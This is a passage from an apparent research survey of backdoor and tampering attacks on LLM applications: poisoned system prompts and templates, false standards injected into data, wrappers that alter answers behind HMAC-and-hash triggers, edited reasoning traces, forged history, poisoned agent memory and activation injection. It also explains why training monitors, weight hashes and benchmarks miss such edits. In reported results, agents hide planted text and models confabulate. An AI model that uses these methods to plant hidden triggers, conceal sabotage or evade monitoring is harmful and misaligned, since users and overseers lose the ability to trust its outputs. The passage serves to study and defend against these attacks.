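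The tests covered five models and eight datasets, with 100 questions per trigger and three repetitions. The table shows the share of triggered questions on which the model produced the attacker's intended answer. It includes only triggers that have a specific target.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama3 | 86.5% | 13.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 66.5% | 94.4% |
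| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 67.2% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 100% | 68.5% | 99.3% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama3 did far worse than the other three models on CSQA and Letter. A model has to solve the problem, notice the feature in its own solution and carry out an extra operation correctly, which these two often failed to do. Guo and colleagues link capability to vulnerability. Their results support this in a practical sense, because an attacker can rely on the newer models to follow a more complicated instruction, but the results don't show that better reasoning makes a model less able to resist one.

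The two triggers that alter a calculation directly are harder to assess, because any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Llama3 got 78.2% of MATH problems wrong without an attack. The reported success rates for these triggers on MATH, 50.4% and 65.5%, are both lower than that, so they are no evidence that the attack did anything. The evidence is much stronger for o1 on GSM8K, where it solved every sampled problem normally and got every triggered one wrong when the attack swapped the operation.

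The hidden instruction also affected some untriggered questions. Llama3's accuracy on Letter fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, while o1's stayed within half a point of normal. Activation was also uneven within solutions when Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 125 GSM8K problems with the rule that changes a number in each addition. The model applied the rule in about half of the eligible first and second steps (47.4% and 51.9%) and in 93.8% of eligible third steps. A solution can therefore contain both a correct addition and a false one, which makes the error look more like carelessness than the result of a rule.

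The instruction also asked the model to keep the altered reasoning close to the honest version so that it would be less conspicuous. With o1, the mean similarity between honest and altered solutions reached 99.6%. That figure compares whole texts, so two solutions that differ in a few digits will score as nearly identical even if a careful reader would spot the error at once. An early version of the instruction made the model write out more of its working than usual, which left one statistical sign of the attack. A small revision removed most of the difference and lowered success on CSQA only from 67.2% to 64.5%.

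In another test, the altered chatbot wrote programs that generate verification codes. When words related to security came up in its reasoning, it replaced a secure source of random numbers with a predictable one and left the rest of the program unchanged. GPT-4o detected this condition almost perfectly across 50 prompts, and the programs still did what the user had asked. Running such a program doesn't reveal the flaw, because a predictable six-digit code looks the same as an unpredictable one.

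### Poisoned system prompts

DarkMind needs a developer who is malicious from the start, whereas Guo and Cai consider an honest application whose system prompt an attacker has edited. A later version of their paper, from October 2025 with Li as an added author, tests three ways of writing the poisoned text. In one result, accuracy on MATH fell from 93.2% to 0.8%.

A drop of that size shows how much the system prompt controls mathematical reasoning, but such an attack would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long. If the poison is active on every request, a few problems with known answers will expose it. The sentiment-scoring attack in the earlier version shifts every rating by a fixed amount. It does less damage per answer and would probably go undetected longer, particularly where no one has a correct score to compare with.

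The researchers also found that the effect persisted over 500 turns of conversation. The wrapper resends the system prompt with every request, and the model continues to treat it as the operator's. Adding a reminder to the prompt as a defence did not work, probably because a reminder can only direct the model back to the operator's instructions, and the model cannot tell which of those the operator actually wrote.

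An attacker who wants to avoid detection by accuracy tests can target only chosen questions. Pham and Le (2025), in *SPECTRE*, do this with system prompts like those developers download from public marketplaces. Their method searches for a prompt that looks harmless and performs well in general but makes the model give a chosen response to specific queries, such as whom to vote for as US president. A user activates the backdoor by asking about the targeted subject. Even if a benchmark included the voting question, it would have no reference answer to mark the response against. Pham and Le later republished the work as *PARASITE* (2026).

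### A false standard supplied in the data

Editing a system prompt or a set of examples requires access to the application. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes an attack that works without this access, by interfering with a model's reasoning through the text it is supposed to judge. Most prompt injections try to replace the task, for instance by making an email assistant leak data instead of summarising. This attack keeps the task but replaces the standard the model uses to carry it out.

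In their example, a spam filter receives an email stating that only messages with active links now count as spam. The model still checks whether the email is spam, but it finds no links and lets the email through. Under the definition, the original instruction stays the same, the injected text does not order a particular label or a different task, and the model's verdict changes.

The attacker first has a second model go through labelled examples and list reasons for each label. Some of these reasons are only tendencies. For example, many spam emails contain links, but an email without one can still be spam. For a given target text, the attacker selects reasons that normally support the correct label but that this text does not meet. The attacker then appends a passage stating that these reasons are the official rules, that the text fails each one, and that the label should therefore be different.

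The victim in the main comparison was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Liu and colleagues counted how many of its originally correct judgements changed.

| Task | Full attack | Full attack, range under three prompt defences | Rules only, no ready-made reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 89.9% | 81.4–91.5% | 61.6% |
| Negative reviews | 78.2% | 72.5–77.4% | 35.3% |
| Spam | 92.7% | 86.9–94.2% | 59.2% |

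In the last column, false rules alone changed between a third and three-fifths of the judgements, so replacing the standard works by itself. But much of the full attack's success came from the finished argument that comes after the rules, including its wrong conclusion. A model that copies a stated conclusion may not be reasoning from a false standard, and this case is close to the direct order that the definition excludes.

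Liu and colleagues argue that defences against prompt injection miss this attack because they are designed to detect a change of goal. On the spam task, adding a defensive instruction to the prompt cut the success rate of an attack that combines several standard injection techniques from 100% to 64.2%, but cut the success rate of their own attack only from 92.7% to 86.9%. However, Topic Attack, an injection method that does change the model's goal, succeeded every time on all three tasks under every prompt defence. An attack on this model could therefore defeat those defences without preserving the goal, so the comparison gives their explanation less support than it first appears to.

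The false standard arrives in an email, a comment or a review. The operator's template, system prompt, examples and wrapper are unchanged, so a check on those files would pass. The same sentence about links would be more dangerous in a system prompt, because it would apply to every email and a filter on incoming data would never scan it.

### Changing the answer after the model has finished

A wrapper can also deceive the user without influencing the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a wrapper that changes the model's response after it is generated. In the notation used earlier, the prompt x, the reasoning r and the answer y are all clean, but the user receives an altered text g(y).

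The word "conjunctive" refers to the activation condition, which depends on two files together. One is the wrapper's code, and the other is a metadata file of the sort that normally holds settings. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, m. The metadata contains two hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from other text. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both fingerprints and makes the change only if

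[HMACₖ(m) = a] ∧ [SHA256(N(W)) = h]

The first condition compares a fingerprint, computed with a secret key k from the marker, with the stored value a. In the second, a function N removes comments and spacing differences from the wrapper W, and the fingerprint of the result is compared with the stored value h. The symbol ∧ means "and", so if either comparison fails, the response goes out unchanged. A substantive edit to the wrapper therefore disables the backdoor. Someone who reads only the metadata sees two meaningless strings.

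Arif and colleagues found that simpler versions of this mechanism, in which the condition was readable in one of the files, were easier to detect by inspection. They also ran the mechanism on fifteen text and image models. Success across many models would be expected, because the wrapper does the same thing whichever model produced the text. Their demonstrations add visible material such as a banner, so they don't test whether a user would believe a subtly altered answer.

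The secret key limits the attack because the published files do not include it, and whoever wants to activate the backdoor must supply it when the application starts. Someone who downloads both files and runs them on their own computer would normally not have the key, so the backdoor would stay inactive. The attacker therefore also needs some influence over the running application's settings, and with that much access may have easier options. The wrapper must also contain code that alters responses after generation, which a reviewer could question without understanding the hashes. Arif and colleagues propose a defence, TIF-BAH, that verifies the wrapper while it runs.

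The model's reasoning may end in one answer while the user reads another. Token probabilities will then be normal, and anyone who examines the reasoning will find it sound. A defender would find the change by recording the model's raw output and comparing it with what the user received.

### Access to prompts in real products

The attacks above are research demonstrations. The public cases show who could have carried out such attacks, and one also shows what an unauthorised edit did.

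CodeWall reported having write access to the system prompts of McKinsey's assistant Lilli, but did not report changing them. McKinsey has said that it fixed the flaw. An intruder with the same access could have added a false step to any worked examples stored in the prompts, or a condition like Pham and Le's that applied to one subject. Consultants who asked about anything else would have received normal answers, and any benchmarks McKinsey ran on the underlying model would not have included the edited prompt.

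Someone changed Grok's system prompt at xAI. The company said in May 2025 that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. By that description, the edit dictated a response rather than altering the steps of an argument. It also had no trigger, which made it easy to notice. Someone with the same access could have added an instruction that applied only to questions on which readers already expect disagreement, and that could have gone unnoticed for much longer. xAI later said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This lets outsiders read the official text, but they can't confirm from it that the running service uses the same prompt.

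## Altered reasoning traces, conversation history and agent memory

An attacker who can write to an application's logs can alter the record of what the model has already said without changing the operator's instructions.

### Why stored state can be attacked

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the text it receives is all it has of its own past. Let s be the system prompt, M the entries that the wrapper loads from the agent's memory, uᵢ the user's i-th message and yᵢ the model's reply to it. When the user sends a third message, the prompt is the rendered form of

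x = (s, M, u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, u₃)

If someone changes y₁ in the database before this call, the model computes its next reply from the altered version and has no other copy to compare it with. The model can still redo a calculation and get a different result, or respond to a sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding text. These responses depend on what the text contains and don't show who wrote it.

The record an attacker edits determines when the damage appears. An edited reasoning trace affects the current problem, for example when an agent pauses to run a tool and the wrapper then returns its earlier reasoning. A forged user or model turn, such as a reply confirming a customer's identity, can affect every later reply in the conversation. A poisoned memory entry may do nothing until the wrapper retrieves it in a later session. If the wrapper retrieves entries only for related requests, the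 attack doesn't change prompts on other subjects, so the entry can be as dormant as a template backdoor.

### Changed digits at the end of a correct calculation

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (*Process or Result?*, 2025) tested reasoning traces with correct steps but false results. They had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solve a problem, then changed one or more digits where its reasoning arrived at a result. They gave five models the same problem and the altered trace, presented as the model's previous thought, and counted only problems that a model could solve without the trace. They use the term "Compromising Thought" for cases where a model adopts the false result even though it can do the calculation.

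One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which equals 159,973,388,714,262. The altered trace gave 159,973,389,714,262, which is one million too high. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication correctly until the last step, adding 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, where it wrote the false result from the trace. Kimi k1.5 made the same kind of error in a word problem about selling eggs. It correctly reached 42,000,000 and 223,104, then gave their sum as 42,225,104 instead of 42,223,104.

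Cui and colleagues measure the effect with a compromising rate:

r = D_T / (2·D_T − D_CPT)

D_T is the number of changed digits. D_CPT is the number of digits in the model's answer that match the changed ones. When o3-mini received a version of the multiplication with two false digits, it repeated both, so r = 2 / (4 − 2) = 1. OpenAI's o1 recalculated the same product correctly, which gives 2 / (4 − 0) = 0.5, so complete resistance scores 0.5 rather than zero. A model that repeated one of the two false digits would score 2 / (4 − 1), or about 0.67.

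The scale also assigns a 2 when D_CPT is greater than D_T. Under the literal definition this cannot happen, because a model cannot repeat more false digits than the trace contains. In the two published examples, DeepSeek-R1 left out the last term of the sum or rounded the product to 160 trillion. These are the model's own calculation errors, and scoring them as twice as bad as full adoption inflates the averages. They also explain why DeepSeek-R1 sometimes scored worse on arithmetic with the strongest warning than with no warning.

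The table shows the average rate on word problems. Each trace contained one false digit, so each answer scored 0.5 or 1. The first warning said that the trace might contain errors. The second said that it did contain errors and told the model to ignore the trace. The third added fixed opening words to the model's answer to force the model to reconsider.

| Model | No warning | Possible errors | Definite errors | Definite errors, fixed opening |
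|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Doubao | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

o1's score of 0.67 means that it adopted the false digit in a third of the six problems. DeepSeek-R1 returned no final answer to three of them, so its scores appear to rest on the other three. The results show that the failure happens in several models, but six problems are too few to estimate reliably how often. Warnings did not help consistently. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao kept the false digit after being told to ignore the trace, and o3-mini did worse with the first two warnings than with none.

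DeepSeek-R1 usually also failed to answer when it was sent its own unaltered reasoning a second time, so the false digit probably didn't cause the failure. An application that replays saved traces could therefore fail in this way without an attacker.

Models resisted better as the number of changed digits grew. Cui and colleagues suggest that the size of the discrepancy matters, and quote a model that spotted a $3,000 difference in a total of about $1.15 billion. They also found that models often spent less time reasoning when given the altered trace, in some cases over 60% less. Checking the trace properly would take longer, because the model would have to solve the problem and then compare the results. On the word problems they timed, o3-mini took longer with the trace than without it, and it was also the most resistant of the five models when given no warning.

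Cui and colleagues then changed the structure of the altered traces for addition problems. They removed the passages where the model reflected on its work, removed those where it verified the result, or inserted unrelated steps about angles. Each change made models more resistant to the false digits, and removing the reflection helped most. They conclude that changed end results do more harm than structural changes.

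The experiment supports a narrower claim, because every restructured trace also contained false digits. Deleting passages may also have helped by removing repetitions of the false number. In one published trace, the wrong sum reappears after a second method of addition, followed by a statement that the answer is correct. Cui and colleagues say their finding partly contradicts work by Li and colleagues, who found that structure matters more than correct content. But Li and colleagues studied what models learn from training examples, so both findings could be true.

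### Forged history and text in the model's own style

In those tests the false trace was part of the user's prompt. An attacker who edits stored state can instead put false text where the wrapper keeps the model's own reasoning, inside the markers that normally enclose it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the markers and the style of the text matter. The false reasoning reached an agent inside a document it had to summarise, so the attack was a prompt injection. Like an edited trace, it relies on the model treating someone else's text as its own deliberation.

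The agents ran on two large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. The planted text led them towards either opening a connection through which an outsider could read secret files or putting a backdoor in a code repository. Each percentage below is the share of 50 runs in which the agent completed the harmful action.

| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, connection | MiniMax-M2.5, repository | GLM-5.2, connection | GLM-5.2, repository |
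|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's style, with markers | 42% | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniMax's style, no markers | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM's style, with markers | 20% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| GLM's style, no markers | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions, with markers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions, no markers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary instructions to take the same actions failed in all 400 runs. Text in the model's own style, with the markers, did best in three of the four combinations of model and action. The exception was the repository action on GLM-5.2, where the only successful run used text in MiniMax's style. Illendula and colleagues note that the text in a model's own style also contained that model's own plan for the task, and a plan that suits the model might succeed whatever its style. The results show that a model's own reasoning is dangerous in an attacker's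 hands, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from the style.

The agents often didn't mention the planted text in their final reply. MiniMax-M2.5 left it out in about 70% of runs when the text was in its own style with the markers, compared with 2% when the text was ordinary instructions with the markers. This count includes failed attacks, so an agent that didn't mention the text had not necessarily been hijacked. When the markers were removed, agents disclosed text in MiniMax's style more often, but disclosure of text in GLM's style stayed about the same or fell. The general tendency toward more disclosure that Illendula and colleagues report therefore doesn't hold for both styles.

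The closest of these experiments to a forged conversation is a separate test that gave three other models fictional customer records and instructions not to reveal them. In one family of attacks, the false text included invented notes that the user had already passed an identity check. These attacks extracted data from Qwen3.8-27B in 8.1% of runs without reasoning markers and 14.6% with them. Across all the attacks in this test, markers raised the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash from 3.8% to 13.4%, but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

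This test put all the invented notes in a single user message, with no earlier conversation. An intruder who could write to a chat database like McKinsey's could put the same claim into a past assistant reply. The prompt would then label the claim as the model's own output, which might make it more convincing, but the test didn't measure that effect.

### Memory entries that act in a later session

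A forged turn stays within one conversation unless the application copies it elsewhere, but agent memory carries text from one session to the next. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack on agent memory into four phases. First, the attacker gets an instruction into the system through a message, a file or a programming interface. The application then saves it in the agent's memory or in a vector store, a database that finds documents by similarity of meaning. Later, a keyword, a user's role, a tool's output or a date triggers the instruction. Finally, the model carries it out as though it were legitimate.

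In a hypothetical case, an attacker's text causes an accounts department's assistant to save a note that invoices from a certain supplier have standing approval. Weeks later, a different employee asks the assistant to process one of these invoices. A filter on that employee's message would find nothing wrong, because the attacker's text had already entered the system.

Atta and colleagues report that they ran about 1,700 tests on five platforms, finishing in June 2025. They classed a test as executed when the model processed the planted instruction and ran its logic.

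| Platform | Tests | Blocked | Ambiguous | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 2.1% | 27.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 | 400 | 0.5% | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 400 | 4.0% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude | 400 | 20.8% | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| ChatGPT | 405 | 84.9% | 0% | 15.1% |

The tests behind these figures covered malicious tools, encoded instructions and planted documents as well as poisoned memory. The paper doesn't report separate results for each, so the figures don't give a success rate for poisoned memory alone. Most evidence for attacks that cross sessions comes from single demonstrations. On Poe, a chatbot platform, text saved in one session triggered invoice-approval logic in another. One test on Mixtral activated tool commands from an earlier session.

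The summary figures also need care. The abstract gives a maximum execution rate of 49%, but Gemini's rate was 70.8%. The overall failure rate of 43% is the unweighted average of the five platforms' rates, and pooling all the tests gives 38%. The paper also claims that its proposed defences, which the lead author's consultancy is developing, would have blocked 84.94% of the attacks, exactly the share that ChatGPT blocked without them. The study gives good reason to treat memory as a route of attack, but its numbers are too unreliable to rank the platforms.

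### An internal edit that replaces the task

All the attacks above leave altered text that someone could inspect. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) studies an edit to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, which leaves no altered text. An attacker would need write access to the running model's internals, which is far more than access to its logs. The experiment is relevant to stored state because it shows what models do when the task they are carrying out conflicts with the text in their context, and one of its controls used edited text.

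Ou first recorded a model's activations at the point where it was about to write a haiku on one topic, such as a quark. The method removes the component that such recordings share and keeps the remainder, v, which is specific to the topic. The model then receives a different request, such as a haiku about a cellphone. At the last positions of that prompt, and in a chosen range of the model's layers, the edit adds v to the activations h:

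h′ = h + v

Nothing else changes. The weights and the prompt text stay the same, and the model generates its reasoning and answer without further interference.

The experiment covered six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights and eight pairs of topics. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four of the models produced final poems that Ou could score, and 95 of their 96 poems were about the injected topic. Their reasoning was about the injected topic from the start and showed no sign of a conflict.

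Ou then added increasingly specific warnings to the prompt, with 96 poems for each condition. A poem counted as recovered only if it was about the true topic alone.

| Warning | Injected topic only | Both topics | Recovered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Re-read the request and check its subject | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| The true topic by name | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

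Warnings that named the topic worked no better than vague ones. The 96 poems came from only 32 combinations of model and topics, and repeated attempts were nearly identical, so small differences between the warnings mean little. The low rate of recovery is better supported, since the 95% interval for every condition falls between 0 and 8%.

Several controls help rule out simpler explanations. Injecting a mismatched concept reduced the average probability of words for the original injected topic from 0.84 to 0.05, so the effect was specific to the concept. A standard steering method, which pushes activations towards a concept throughout generation, either left the topic unchanged or made the model repeat itself, and never produced a coherent poem on the wrong topic. Ou also placed the request and the warning before the edited part of the prompt, so the edit did not touch the words naming the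 true topic. The model still misquoted them in seven of eight cases.

In the control most useful for understanding stored state, Ou wrote the wrong topic into the request as ordinary text, without any internal edit, and kept the warning that named the right topic. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the warning in six of eight cases. A specific correction may therefore counteract some edits to text, but this was a small test on one small model, and whoever writes the correction has to know the original text.

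Some models explained the conflict by inventing a mistake on the user's part. In one case, where the true topic was a quark and the injected one an antibiotic, the model reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves. In the model Ou examined for this behavior, such explanations appeared in 8% of reasoning texts after the vague warning and 46% after the warning that named the topic. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the assistant was helpfully adapting to the user's change of mind.

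The edit also worked on the language of the answer, its format and an instruction not to write a haiku, but those results are single examples from one model. In each example, a later message stating the true request restored the right output. It is not known whether the effect extends to larger models or higher-stakes tasks.

### Whether models detect edits to their reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked models whether someone had edited their reasoning. They tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on questions from two sets of difficult multiple-choice problems and a mathematics competition. They edited half of the reasoning traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They put each trace where the model's own reasoning belongs and told the model in the prompt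 that an edit was possible.

Across the experiments they made six kinds of edit:

- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole text
- substituting another model's trace for the same problem

Detection accuracy was usually only slightly above 50%, and the difference was often small enough to be due to chance. In most of the multiple-choice results, models could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. When the prompt did not mention possible edits, they did not comment on a missing half or a substituted trace. Napa and colleagues also gave models the first half of a trace and asked them to note any edits while continuing it. The models' accuracy on this task was mostly similar or lower.

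Models generally detected an irrelevant step most easily, but the example was obvious, a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When the inserted step concerned the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. Missed edits alone can't explain that result, since a model that always answered "unmodified" would score 50%. The models must have reported edits more often in untouched traces than in edited ones, or given verdicts that the scoring program could not parse.

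Models detected changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own, and none of the differences on the general-knowledge questions was statistically significant. A model that could recognise its own way of reasoning should have done better with its own traces. The successful detections seem to have come from oddities that any careful reader could find. In one, Qwen3-235B pointed out that the reasoning attached the wrong letters to the answer options.

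In most cases, finding the edit was even harder. In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked where it was. On the general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but the rate for a deleted or paraphrased step was in the low single digits. In one of the few successes with a deleted step, Kimi K2.5 reported that the reasoning went from option G to option I without discussing H.

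Many of these edits were harmless. A paraphrase can leave every step valid, so a model that overlooks it may still answer correctly. The study therefore measures whether models recognise editing, not whether false steps mislead them. It cites informal 2025 work by Cywiński and colleagues, who also found that models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice one that contradicted instructions or affected a decision. A false step that changes an answer might therefore be easier to notice than a paraphrase, but this is not guaranteed, as shown by the models that copied a false product instead of using their own correct sums.

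### Swapped words and rising surprisal

Asking a model directly about tampering may prompt it to look for tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) recorded what models did when they were not asked about it. While a model writes its answer, the test replaces each "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model has to continue from the altered text.

Cetoli measured the surprisal of the tokens that followed each swap. If p is the probability that the model gave to a token just before producing it, the token's surprisal is

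surprisal = −ln p

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 0.1 has about 2.3. The measurement averages surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap, excluding the swapped word, and compares it with the average for an undisturbed answer to the same question.

The test used 100 simple factual questions, with 101 replacements for each, on 19 open models, for a total of 191,900 trials. Surprisal rose in every model, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. This means that the typical probability of a token (the geometric mean) fell by about 6% in the model with the smallest rise and about 42% in the model with the largest.

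Three of the 19 tested language models judged the replies by majority vote. Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Even that small figure overstates correct detection, because one of the published examples wrongly placed the substitution in the user's question. Models more often attributed the odd word to a typing error, a joke or the user. For example, one model apologised for writing "Rowboat" when asked how many days are in a week, and explained what it had meant to say.

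The size of the rise in a model's surprisal did not predict how often the model flagged an odd word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise and flagged an odd word in 13% of replies. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest, at 0.40 nats, and flagged one in 3% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B flagged one most often, in 46% of replies, with a rise of only 0.18 nats.

The test may make reporting needlessly hard. The program kept replacing "the" while models were commenting on the problem, which garbled some of their explanations. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and the incoherence may also account for part of the rise in surprisal. Still, many models remarked on the odd word clearly enough for the judges to record it, and almost none of them identified the cause.

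### Why the internal signal does not become a report

Surprisal rises when the next tokens become harder to predict. This happens whenever strange text enters the sequence, whoever wrote it, even if the model does not represent the idea of tampering. A program with access to the probabilities can calculate the rise directly. But the model has to generate a report of tampering, and it will do so only if that report is a probable continuation of the text so far.

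A model that attributes an odd inserted word to its own mistake is wrong, but the inference is reasonable given the text it has. Training text is full of typing errors, slips and self-corrections, and it presumably contains few cases of someone changing a writer's words mid-sentence, so tampering is usually a less probable explanation. Nothing in the token sequence marks a word as an insertion.

An internal response can also have no effect on what the model writes. Ou measured attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when computing the next one. After the internal edit, a 7-billion-parameter model attended to the true topic two to three times as strongly as normal. Blocking that attention in an unedited run made the model lose the true topic completely, but with the edit in place, the model still wrote about the injected topic every time. The model was still processing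 the correct request, but this no longer influenced the answer.

Edited stored state probably gives the model a weaker sign of tampering than either experiment did. "Scarf" in place of "the" is jarring, but one wrong digit in a fifteen-digit product looks like any other digit, and a forged reply can be ordinary prose. When the wrapper sends back an edited trace in a new call, the model also lacks the probabilities it computed while writing the original. An operator therefore cannot rely on the model to report tampering and needs an external check, such as a signature on the stored text or a separate monitor of the reasoning.

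More capable models may be better at detecting edits. Lindsey, whom Ou cites, found that models could sometimes identify a concept injected into their activations as foreign, most strongly in frontier models with relevant training. According to Ou, the results differ because Lindsey added a separate concept, which a model could compare with an intact request, while the haiku edit altered the representation of the request itself. Napa and colleagues expect the leading proprietary models to be the most likely to detect edits, but could not test them because their interfaces do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

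## Why loss and gradient statistics do not register the change

An operator who can't rely on the model to report tampering also can't rely on much of the monitoring that AI developers already do, because it tracks training, and editing a prompt involves no training.

### What training monitors look for

Engineers follow a few numbers while a model trains. The loss should fall gradually, and a sudden jump (a loss spike) can mean corrupt data or a numerical fault. A very large gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) is a sign of an unstable update. Engineers follow more curves in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the weights shift towards the answers that scored better. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, lists the gradient norm, entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next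 tokens) and KL divergence (how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model) among the standard curves. The system's dashboard also shows full transcripts, so an engineer can trace a suspicious curve to what the agent did.

Some defences against poisoned training data use the same quantities. *GradSentry* (2026) computes a separate gradient for each fine-tuning example before training begins. A clean example mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, so its gradient is concentrated in a few dominant directions. A poisoned example also introduces the backdoor, which spreads its gradient over more directions. *GradSentry* measures this spread by spectral entropy, which is 0 for a gradient with all its strength in one direction and ln 4, or about 1.39, for one spread evenly over four. It treats examples with high entropy as suspect.

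*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps, 2025) audits whoever is training the model. It checks each weight update against the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and allows for harmless jumps in the loss. In most of the models tested, it could detect an attack once 10% of the examples in a training step were poisoned. The study also found that poisoning 10% of a batch could already give an attacker a high success rate, so the detector has little margin.

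A third, simpler defence discards examples on which a model has unusually high perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. All three defences rely on poisoned training leaving behind an unusual example or update.

### Why their readings stay the same

Let θ be the model's weights and R the training record, which includes the data, losses, gradients and checkpoints. A training monitor computes a score from these:

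S = f(θ, R)

The chat template is not one of the inputs. If someone replaces template T with T′ after training, θ and R stay as they were, so S does too. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold c. Then

P(S > c | tampered) = P(S > c | clean)

A monitor that flags 3% of clean models will also flag 3% of tampered ones. If an operator lowered the threshold until the monitor caught half of the tampered models, it would also flag half of the clean ones.

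The AUROC follows in the same way. It counts a tie as half a success:

AUROC = P(S_tampered > S_clean) + ½ · P(S_tampered = S_clean) = ½

Comparing the same model's scores before and after the edit always gives a tie. When the comparison is between different models drawn at random, the tampered one is equally likely to have the higher or lower score. A more sophisticated f would not help, because its inputs contain no information about the edit.

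The result assumes that attackers do not choose their targets by something the monitor measures. If they mostly tampered with badly trained models, a training monitor would beat chance, but only by detecting which models attackers prefer, not the edit itself. The result still holds if attackers quantise the model. Honest redistributors also quantise models, so the resulting weight changes do not by themselves indicate tampering.

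A hash of the weights misses a tampered template for the same reason, since the weights are still the ones the developer released. A hash of a whole GGUF file would change, but only because the file also contains the template. Loss, gradient statistics and weight hashes also miss edits to system prompts, worked examples, saved conversations and wrappers, none of which are in θ or R.

Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their paper on STAR. They say that detectors that examine weights or activations don't apply to these attacks, because the parameters are intact. They also rule out CleanGen, a defence that compares a poisoned model with a clean reference model, because the model under attack is itself the clean model. Their argument holds for weights but is too broad for activations, which also depend on the prompt. A detector that recorded activations on a fixed set of clean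 prompts would find no difference, but it might find one if it recorded them during a triggered request, when the payload is part of the model's input.

### Test scores on held-out prompts

Developers also measure loss or accuracy on questions held out of training. These scores depend on the prompts as well as the weights, so what they can reveal depends on how the test program, or harness, builds its prompts.

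An evaluation harness that formats questions with its own template never runs the altered one, so its scores stay the same. Some evaluations use no template. *Watch the Weights* (2025), a study of monitoring fine-tuned models through their weights, notes that the original code for the backdoor-attack benchmark BackdoorLLM evaluated models without a prompt template.

If the harness does load the template shipped with the model, the altered code runs, but the attack's effect is diluted. Suppose the trigger appears in a share q of the test prompts. The average accuracy then falls by

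q × (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack)

In the template tests by Fogel and colleagues, mean accuracy was 0.896 without the trigger and 0.148 with it. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, average accuracy falls by 0.001 × 0.748, or about 0.00075. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.896 measured on 500 questions is √(0.896 × 0.104 / 500), or about 0.014, which is about 18 times as large as the drop.

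| Share of prompts with the trigger | Fall in average accuracy | Fall in standard errors (500 questions) | Chance that 500 prompts contain any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.075 | 5.5 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0075 | 0.55 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.055 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000075 | 0.0055 | 5% |

If one question in 1,000 contains the trigger, most tests of 500 questions would not include it. A test of about 3,000 questions would have a 95% chance of including it, but would contain about three triggered prompts and more than 300 ordinary mistakes. The test would need roughly 670,000 questions for the fall in the average to reach two standard errors.

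Running the same questions through both templates is much more sensitive because ordinary mistakes appear in both runs and cancel out. But with 500 questions and a trigger rate of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one correct answer becomes wrong is still only about 31%. A single changed answer would also be hard to interpret, since numerical differences between runs can change answers too. This test also requires the original template, and a tester who has it can compare the two templates directly.

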